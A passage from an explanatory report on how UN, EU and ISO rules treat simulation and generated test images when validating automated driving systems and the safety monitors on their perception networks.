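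The comparison can cover a camera model alone or the complete system, and suggested measures include detection rates. Software with random elements must be able to repeat a run exactly. For a diffusion model, that would mean saving the weights, prompt and random starting noise used for every test image.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer defines how close the agreement must be. A manufacturer could therefore choose a realism score on which its generator does well, although the paired study described above would provide more relevant evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking in March 2026 but did not change these principles. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems, which leave responsibility with the driver, and has a separate annex on the credibility of simulations.

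A UN forum adopted new global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. The package includes Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

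The drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in traffic than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Even the tests that confirm a manufacturer's claims may be virtual, as long as they stay within what the simulation can do, according to a European Commission note of April 2026 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A proposed amendment from June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation. A manufacturer that tests its monitor on generated fog would have to state, for instance, that the results do not cover pedestrians beyond a certain distance.

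Two ISO documents guide the engineering work behind such a safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a network misreading a scene. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, describe its 2019 predecessor, which sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers should discover unknown dangers and then make the known ones safe. Henriksson and colleagues argue that for perception networks this process should lead to a requirement for a safety monitor. Generated images work well for making known dangers safe, because a team can produce many versions of each one. They are less suited to discovering unknown dangers, because somebody has to choose what to generate. Randomly selected real drives therefore remain necessary.

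ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the datasets used for training and testing. It is a preliminary specification, which ISO has to turn into a full standard within six years or withdraw.
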